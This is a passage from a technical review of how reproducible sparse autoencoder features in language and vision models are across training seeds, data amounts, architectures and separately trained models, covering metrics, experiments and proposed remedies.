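Features found in only one SAE can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from 40 examples of text, then tested whether the model could use the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. Features that recurred in more SAEs scored better on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and was vaguely described as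 responding to single characters inside longer words. One training run can therefore miss an interpretable feature, and a good description does not mean the feature will recur.

### The probability that a feature reappears

A comparison of two SAEs classifies each feature as shared or unshared, but the same feature might have a counterpart in one new run and not in the next. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature recurs across 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and every run used the same data in the same order.

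They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95, using the same cut-off of 0.7 but comparing only decoder directions. The estimated reappearance probability of feature i is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs that contain feature i) / 95

They call a feature stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these definitions, 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. The mean probability was about 0.75.

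Thirty-eight percent of features fall between the stable and unstable ends of the range, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe relatively few as lying in the middle. These features must reappear in roughly 60 percent of runs on average for the overall mean to be 0.75.

Every model, layer and dictionary size tested had a large group of stable features and a smaller group of unstable ones. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, Google's open language model, the share of unstable features was generally smaller in deeper layers. Some of the Pythia SAEs did not follow this pattern.

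### ReLU is more stable than TopK, at a price

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer with the same dictionary size. JumpReLU, one of the types in the table, has a learned threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero below it. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
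|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about as many active features as the TopK SAE, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but it leaves 16.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 percent for TopK. Part of its stability could come from this worse reconstruction, which may leave out the parts of the activations on which runs would differ.

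Comparing the ReLU SAE with 91 active features to the TopK SAE with 32 is fairer, because they reconstruct the activations about equally well. The ReLU SAE is much more stable, although it needs nearly three times as many active features. This trade-off between stability and sparsity varies with the type of SAE. At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable features as TopK.

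Within the TopK rows, a larger k improves the reconstruction and lowers stability, which agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia.

### Why 30, 42 and 75 percent are compatible

If the features of one SAE have a mean probability of 0.75 of reappearing in another, then two SAEs share 75 percent of their features on average. Paulo and Belrose report much lower figures, but the measurements differ in several ways.

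| | Llama 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Activations | Feed-forward output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Directions that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Features shared by two SAEs | 30% | 42% | 75% |

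The matching rule is probably an important reason for the gap. A feature whose decoder direction recurs but whose encoder direction does not counts as shared in the last column but not in the other two. The looser rule can only raise the overlap. The dictionaries also differ in size, and larger ones overlap less.

Gerasimov and colleagues allow several features to share a counterpart, but this difference matters very little. When they switched to one-to-one matching, 97.8 percent of the features matched under at least one method were matched under both.

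The 30 and 42 percent figures come from the same rule, so the gap between them must reflect the models and the SAEs. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the encoder requirement. Applying both rules to the same pair of SAEs would separate the effect of that requirement from the effects of the model and the dictionary size.

The percentages of features found in only one of nine runs (35 percent) and of features called unstable (10 percent) also measure different quantities. They involve the same differences in matching rule and SAE, and are based on different numbers of runs.

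### A score without a cut-off

All these percentages depend on a threshold of 0.7. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a score that avoids one, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with decoder directions a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, it is

PW-MCC = max over p of (1/n) · [|cos(a₁, b_p(1))| + … + |cos(aₙ, b_p(n))|]

where p is a one-to-one matching. The score is the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs, ignoring sign, under the matching that makes this average highest. It equals 1 if the two dictionaries contain the same directions in a different order.

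TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Song and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that SAE features can't be consistent. They tried various settings for each type of SAE and kept those with the highest PW-MCC, so the score may be higher than an ordinary run would give.

A score of 0.80 is also an average cosine similarity, not the percentage of features that the SAEs share. If every pair had a cosine of 0.8, all of them would pass the 0.7 threshold. The average would also be about 0.8 if a little over a third of the pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine just under 0.7, but then only the identical pairs would pass. The score therefore can't confirm or refute the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found, particularly since it doesn't take the encoder into account.

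The average hides large differences between common and rare features. Song and colleagues grouped the TopK features by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity to partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average came from only 20 pairs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that features with similar directions usually have similar meanings.

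Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial activations generated from a fixed set of true features. When an SAE had exactly as many features as the data, PW-MCC tracked how well the SAE recovered the true ones. With 160 SAE features for 80 true ones, the SAE recovered the true features well, scoring 0.95 on the same measure, but two SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77 because each run could use its spare features differently. Two runs can therefore have a low PW-MCC even when both have recovered the true features well.

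Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that a highly consistent dictionary can still lead to plausible but wrong explanations of how the model works.

Song and colleagues find TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, but two other studies, by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, find the reverse. This may be because many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were almost never active, and these matched poorly and lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on how well the training recipe keeps features active, as well as on the activation function.

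### Stable features do most of the work

If unstable features mattered as much as stable ones, a single SAE would be an unreliable guide to what the model computes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether they do by setting randomly chosen features to zero and measuring the damage. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for unstable features being active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones.

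Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable features reduced it substantially. Removing stable features also harmed GPT-2's next-token prediction much more when the reconstructions were fed back into the model.

Unstable features may matter so little overall partly because they are active less often. Of the 64 features active on a typical token, about 38 are stable and only 3 are unstable. Frequency can't be the whole reason, because four unstable features together are active more often than one stable feature. More stable features than unstable ones are also very strongly active when they are on.

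These are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature that is essential for one document in ten thousand would barely affect them.

Stable and unstable features also differ in what they respond to. In automatically generated descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 percent of unstable features and 32 percent of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88 percent accuracy on a test set of 100. These results are mildly encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the features that recur look more like concepts than the unstable ones, which look more like accidents of spelling.

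### A control with an untrained model

Stable features could result from how SAEs are trained rather than from structure the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and SAE settings as before.

The stable share collapsed and most features became unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.7. The recurrence of features in the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on structure that the model acquired in training. This result is cleaner than those for single neurons, where Brown and colleagues found that untrained networks often matched each other better than trained ones did.

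Many of the random model's SAE features still received high scores for how well their automatic descriptions predicted their activity. An SAE can produce features that look interpretable even when the network has learned nothing, so checking whether features recur adds information that the descriptions lack.

### Whether a matched feature has the same effect

Researchers often use an SAE feature to change a model, for instance by removing the feature to see what happens. Even when features from two seeds match closely in direction, removing one may not have the same effect as removing the other. Li (2026) tested this directly in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

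The experiment used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors, one for each patch. Li trained five ReLU SAEs with different seeds on one layer, sampled 128 features from each, and matched them to the other four by decoder direction. That gives 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, the procedure was:

1. Subtract the first feature's contribution from the layer, run the rest of the model, and record the change in its output, δ.
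2. Do the same with the partner from the other SAE and record the change, δ′.
3. Compute the error, summing over all patches of 500 test images:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much passes, with an error of exactly 0.25. In the table, a close match is a pair whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities both exceed 0.7, which is nearly the same criterion that Paulo and Belrose used.

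| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Close matches | Pairs that pass | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |

No pair outside the close matches passed in any of these settings, so the 0.7 criterion worked well for ruling features out. However, 11 to 41 percent of the features that met it had noticeably different effects. A shared fraction based on cosine similarity can therefore overstate how many features are interchangeable.

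Chance does not explain the passes. When Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 9,600 pairs passed. Shuffling the partners among trained features also gave no passes in 4,608 attempts.

Some algebra shows why a close match can fail. At the layer where the removal takes place, before the rest of the model runs, the error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, and ρ measures how similar the two features' activity is across patches (1 if they are active in the same places and in the same proportions). The overall strength of the partner's activity relative to the first feature's is r. The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². For an error of 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach that, even if they are active on exactly the same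 patches.

The later layers could shrink or magnify the difference, but they rarely changed whether a pair passed. The error at the edited layer correctly predicted the result for about 99 percent of pairs. Researchers can therefore screen most pairs using this error, which takes less compute, and run the full test only where the final effect matters.

A feature without a close partner might still have its effect spread over several features in the other SAE. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE to imitate the first feature's contribution. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in the DINOv2 layer 6 setting. Among the pairs that were not close matches, at most 11 passed in any setting. So most of the missing features had not simply been split into pieces that a fixed set of weights could recombine.

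The large differences between settings are harder to interpret. In a preliminary experiment on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, 41 percent of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the share to 70 percent, which agrees with the effect of dictionary size in language models. The SAEs at layer 6 did worst, but they also had 552 features active on each patch, compared with 76 for the smaller SAEs at layer 11, so this density may matter more than the depth of the layer.

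These SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the combination that produced almost no unstable features in GPT-2, yet only a fifth of the pairs at layer 6 were close matches. Li trained each SAE on just 4,000 images, or about a million patches for DINOv2, repeated about 80 times. The stability of ReLU SAEs evidently depends on other conditions, possibly including the number of distinct training examples.

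### Whether more data makes features reproducible

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for three language models on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens. They used the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose to compare each SAE with one of the same design trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of shared features. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.

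| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The shared fraction rose with more data in every row and was higher for ReLU than for BatchTopK throughout. The BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma trained on only 5 million tokens preserved the model's next-token predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million, but they shared just 2 percent of their features with the larger-data SAE. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same features.

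Many features began to resemble their eventual counterparts much earlier. For the same Gemma SAE at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67 percent of features, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. More data mainly made these pairs more similar.

These are not comparisons between seeds, and they may make the features look more reproducible than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. Each dictionary has thousands of positions, so this is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. The smaller-data SAEs may also have had less training, not just less varied data. Ghosh and colleagues report keeping the number of training steps fixed and using each activation only once, but they could not have done both with a constant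 batch size.

The best evidence on larger amounts of data comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who varied the seed and trained their TopK SAEs for GPT-2 on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 percent, dropping only about 2 percentage points between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. The stable share was still rising at that point, but more and more slowly.

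Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as the data grow if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its features, and training gets close to it. The plateau in GPT-2 suggests that at least one of these two conditions fails for part of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the problem to training, because the SAE's loss has many local optima in which a run can get stuck. The other possibility is that several dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well, in which case SAEs could learn different features however much data they were trained on.

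## Why sparse autoencoder features differ while their subspaces recur

Features that don't recur individually may still lie in a region of activation space common to all runs. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such a region in their 96 SAEs for GPT-2.

### Unstable features share a region

They first measured how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. Put the decoder directions of a group of features side by side as the columns of a matrix, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values, one for each main direction. With pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

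effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

Columns have an effective rank of 10 if they extend equally along ten directions and no others. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. The groups in the table are the same size.

| Reappearance probability | Effective rank ÷ 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
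| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but 450 to 500 dimensions is still more than half of the space.

Next, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r directions along which one seed's unstable features extend furthest, and computed how much of another seed's unstable features they capture:

transfer = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

Here X holds the second seed's unstable directions, and P projects them onto the r directions from the first seed. The captured share was close to what the second seed's own best r directions capture. A high share means less when r is large, because r random directions capture r/768 on average. For r = 450, that is 59 percent.

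A logistic regression trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions alone reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.73 for features that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most a tenth of runs. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. The classifier did almost as well on features from a different seed, so unstable features point into a recognizable part of activation space that is much the same in every run.

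If two runs have different bases for a region this large, almost none of their features match, because two random directions in 500 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.045, far below the cut-off of 0.7. But the findings would be the same if the region held many thousands of real features and each run found a different sample of them.

### A synthetic model with a crowded plane

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial activations to show that basis ambiguity can make features unstable. They built the 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, each with strength 1.

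TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and these features reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and their learned directions matched the true ones poorly. But the subspaces learned for these 20 features overlapped across seeds clearly more than random subspaces would. The same pattern held at other sparsity levels and subspace sizes.

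A free choice of basis within the plane can't alone produce a probability as low as 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45.6 degrees on either side of a feature, which covers a quarter of the circle. If a second SAE had 20 random directions in the plane, the chance that all of them would fall outside that range is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. So either the SAEs learned far fewer than 20 directions there, or the directions pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps by mixing in some of the generic features. The experiment shows that crowding features into a few dimensions makes them unstable, but the runs seem to differ by more than a rotation within a shared plane.

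The data still contained the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, and subtracted the contributions of all the other active features. The remainder should be close to one of the true features in the plane. They clustered the remainders and replaced the unstable directions with the cluster centres, which brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. However, reconstruction did not improve when they froze the new directions and retrained the encoder. Minimising reconstruction error therefore did little to push the SAE towards this basis, even though the basis could be identified from the data.

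Gerasimov and colleagues present basis ambiguity as a sufficient mechanism for unstable features, but say their results do not prove that it produces every unstable feature in a real model.

### Concepts that fill a curved region

A single direction can represent how strongly something is present, but some concepts have more structure. The days of the week form a cycle, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B their activations lie roughly on a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies such curved regions, called manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape of the region affects what the model does.

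An SAE can capture such a region with a small, fixed group of features that span it and are active throughout it, or tile it with features that each respond to only one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues also describe a mixed case, dilution, in which many redundant features overlap. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, capture worked best when about four features were active at a time, and raising that number led to dilution. This agrees with the finding that TopK features for GPT-2 become less stable as k increases, since redundant features give each run more ways to divide up the same region.

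Five types of SAE trained on a middle layer of Llama used, on average, many more features to reconstruct a concept than the number of dimensions the concept occupied. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active at ten-year intervals, and others that represented the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why features are unstable, because they can tile the same region in many equally good ways. This is an inference from the geometry, and the main experiments compare SAE types and sparsity levels, not seeds.

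A circle shows why the explanation is appealing and where it is limited. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE covers it with eight evenly spaced directions, using one at a time. The average squared error is about 5 percent of the variance wherever the first direction points, so only the seed determines the placement. But every direction in one such set is within 22.5 degrees of some direction in any other set. The cosine between them is therefore at least 0.92, and every feature would count as shared.

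Simple loops therefore can't account for many unmatched features unless very few directions cover each loop. The explanation works better for regions with many dimensions. In ten dimensions, less than 1 percent of all directions lie within 45.6 degrees of a given one, so two good tilings could easily have no matching features.

If features do tile a concept, comparing them one by one is the wrong test. Bhalla and colleagues took three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to sort them by concept. Decoder cosines failed to do so. Two measures of which features tend to be active together succeeded. One of these, a pairwise Ising model borrowed from physics, fits a coupling Jᵢⱼ to every pair of features:

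p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 otherwise, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. Features that capture a region together have positive couplings, and features that tile separate stretches of it have negative ones. Researchers could test the explanation by grouping features this way for two seeds and checking whether the groups match even where the individual features do not.

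### Features split and merge with dictionary size

A dictionary could also vary because there is no natural level of detail at which to stop dividing concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined eight GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, and asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique, complete set of indivisible features.

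SAE stitching, a method from Leask and colleagues, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. When they moved features from the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature one, those with no counterpart above a cosine similarity of 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and the rest tended to increase it. This gives the common cut-off of 0.7 some practical support, but only for these SAEs, and they used 0.4 for Gemma 2.

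Of the 1,536 features, 657 fell below the cut-off. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. Across the eight SAEs, the error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, without levelling off.

Some features of the smaller SAEs split into more specific ones in the larger SAEs. Others merged, so that one feature in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one. Sparsity encourages merging. Suppose a text is in French and about cooking, and the model represents these properties by two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. With two separate features, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same vector with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, the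 merged feature counts as one of the k active features instead of two. A dictionary for four languages and five topics needs 9 separate features but 20 merged ones, so larger dictionaries have more room for merging.

To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so these parts don't fully account for the features.

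These SAEs differ in size, so comparing them doesn't directly show what changing the seed does. Even at a fixed size, an SAE may have room for only some of the features, and Song and colleagues used synthetic data to study which ones it learns. When an SAE had 80 features for data with 800 true ones, its directions had an average cosine of 0.75 with the true features they matched. Two such SAEs had an average cosine of only 0.60 with each other.

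They then divided the 800 true features into ten equal clusters, with the second cluster half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The number of SAE features assigned to a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 36 of the 80 SAE features and the rarest gets fewer than two. The seed may then determine which rare features the SAE learns, which would help explain why rare features match less well across seeds in real models.

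Increasing the dictionary size does not reliably make features more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2, but increased it from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

SAE stitching could also test whether an unmatched feature from one seed carries information that another seed's SAE lacks, which the geometry alone can't determine. If adding the feature to the other SAE lowers its error, that SAE lacked the information. If the error rises, the other SAE probably represents the same information in a different basis.

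### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Under strict conditions, only one dictionary can describe the data. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about dictionaries A and codes f, where each code has at most k nonzero entries and each activation is Af. The theorem requires the spark condition, which says that for any two such codes,

Af = Af′ only if f = f′

This condition is equivalent to every set of 2k columns of A being linearly independent. Suppose two dictionaries with n features both meet it and reproduce the data exactly, using at most k features for each example. If the data contain a suitable set of k · C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n, then the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their columns.

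Three features in one plane break the spark condition when k is at least 2. Each is a weighted sum of the other two, so an input containing only the first feature can also be described using the other two. This is why the crowded plane in the synthetic model breaks the condition. A dictionary also breaks it by containing a merged feature together with all its parts, or, if k is large enough, by tiling a region with more features than the region has dimensions. Breaking the condition removes the guarantee, but the data may still have a preferred dictionary. In the synthetic model, clustering the remainders recovered much of one.

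Real activations also fail to meet the theorem's other conditions. The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 do not reconstruct the activations exactly. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, the theorem's set of examples would have about 10³⁶³ members, far more than any training set could contain.

In their 2025 version, Song and colleagues argued that training a TopK SAE directly optimizes for the conditions of the theorem. They are more cautious in the 2026 version. TopK guarantees the required sparsity, and researchers can measure the reconstruction error. They can also check the round trip, which means decoding a sparse code and encoding the result to see whether it matches the original code. An exact round trip for every k-sparse code implies the spark condition. But nobody can verify that real activations contain the required examples, so Song and colleagues now treat agreement between SAEs on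 real models as evidence of approximate consistency, with no formal guarantee.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an SAE to succeed. In a small test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The TopK SAEs used 50,000 examples, although the formula gives 940,800. But ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs in GPT-2, so success in such a simple test does not reliably predict which design will be more consistent on a real model.

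### Starting from features that recur

Even if one dictionary were best, different runs might get stuck before reaching it, as Paulo and Belrose suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this explanation and also provides a remedy:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds and pool their features.
2. Remove near duplicates, using a cosine of 0.7 as the cut-off.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature reappears across the runs.
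4. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappear most often, and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The pooled SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable features. After the same brief training, an SAE that started from the least reproducible features did worse than one that started from random weights. The pooled SAE scored slightly higher on automatic interpretability (0.850 against 0.818) but somewhat worse on two tests of targeted editing (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

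A much more stable dictionary with nearly the same reconstruction exists, and ordinary training from random weights does not find it, which is some evidence that runs get stuck. But further training made some of the pooled features less reproducible, even though all of them started with a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more. If instability came only from poor stopping points, a good start should have prevented this. It seems more likely that many dictionaries score almost equally well on the training objective, and that unstable directions sometimes improve the score slightly. Clearly unequal final losses between ordinary runs would be better evidence that some of them get stuck.

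Pooling comes closest to uncovering a shared basis, because nothing in the original SAEs' training encouraged them to agree. But it does this only for features that already recur. It mostly replaces the unstable features with others and leaves their basis unresolved. Part of the improvement in stability also results from the method itself, which selects features by how often they reappear. A stricter test would build two pooled SAEs from separate sets of runs and compare them.

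### Constraining the dictionary

Other remedies change how each SAE learns. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder:

extra loss = λ · (‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

When training fixes every decoder column at length 1, the second term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that recurred across three seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. A feature counted as live if its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

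However, about 90 percent of the features collapsed. With 40 features active at a time, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features therefore rose from about 330 (2 percent of the full dictionary) to about 600 (35 percent of the surviving features), a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. The 2 percent baseline was also unusually low compared with the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found for two SAEs on the larger Pythia-160M.

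The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not train one to check. The penalty doesn't specify which directions to keep, so agreement between runs on the remaining features is some evidence of shared structure in the activations. But the penalty also pushes every run toward small encoder weights, which could favour the same features for reasons unrelated to what the model uses.

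Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and others proposed in 2025 for vision models, tie each feature to reference points derived from the training data. This gives different seeds a common anchor, so the agreement between their features partly reflects the constraint. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with archetypal SAEs on language model activations, and Song and colleagues warn that the constraint may reduce the dictionary's ability to represent the data.

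Another 2025 method puts the features in a fixed order and requires several initial portions of the list, each longer than the last, to reconstruct the activation on their own. This requirement can select a basis as well as an order. The order itself adds nothing, because matching already ignores it. Principal component analysis works similarly. An ordinary linear autoencoder determines only a subspace, but requiring the first direction to reconstruct the data as well as possible alone, then the first two together, and so on, usually gives a unique set of directions. Those directions are reproducible, but they are not guaranteed to be the features the model uses.

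Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features. With 64 active features in GPT-2, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8 to 2.8 percent, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. They also changed the reconstruction loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This could reduce instability but made ordinary reconstruction much worse.

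High agreement between seeds under any one of these constraints can't show whether the shared basis comes from the activations or from the constraint. Comparing dictionaries trained under different constraints would be more informative. If archetypal and ordered SAEs for the same model learned the same features, that basis would probably reflect structure in the activations. If SAEs agreed only with others trained under the same constraint, the constraint would more likely explain the agreement.

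## Features and attention heads in separately trained language models

The SAE studies so far kept one language model fixed and retrained only the dictionary. Comparing the features of two language models is harder, because the dictionaries would differ even if the models were identical, as Paulo and Belrose found.

### Matching features by their activity

The decoder directions of two models lie in different spaces, which may not even have the same number of dimensions: activation vectors have 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M. Researchers therefore match features by their activity on the same text, token by token. If vᵢ is the activity of feature i in one model and wⱼ that of feature j in the other, their correlation is

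corr(i, j) = average of (vᵢ − mean of vᵢ)(wⱼ − mean of wⱼ) / (sd of vᵢ · sd of wⱼ)

where sd is the standard deviation. Each feature in the first model gets the highest correlation it has with any feature in the second. The models need the same tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens, so that their lists of activity line up.

The correlation between sparse features is easy to interpret. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens in a million, always at the same strength, and 700 of those tokens are the same, their correlation is 0.70. It would be lower if the features were active on the same tokens but at different strengths.

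In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared features across two one-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. They trained a separate SAE on each. The median feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. Features therefore matched more closely across the models than neurons did, as one would expect if most neurons respond to mixtures of features. But the transformers and the SAEs both differed, so either could explain why the feature correlation was below 1.

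The researchers also checked whether matched features had the same effect on the model's predictions. Features with similar activity usually had similar effects on the token that actually followed, but many differed in their effects across all possible next tokens. Two features for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 in their activity, but only 0.23 in how much they raised or lowered each possible next token. Another pair, for the abbreviated name of a scientific journal in citations, had a correlation of 0.98 in activity and a negative correlation in effects. Both features strongly predicted the full stop that comes next, and they differed only on tokens that were implausible there.

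### How much of the disagreement comes from the SAEs

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) separated the two sources of disagreement. It mainly compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and carries information forward in a running internal state. Both models learned from the same text collection. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated feature over 1 million tokens.

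They then repeated the search with a second Pythia, trained with different starting weights and data order, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. For the larger models, the second Pythia was an earlier version of the same model instead of one trained from a new seed. The table gives the average best correlation.

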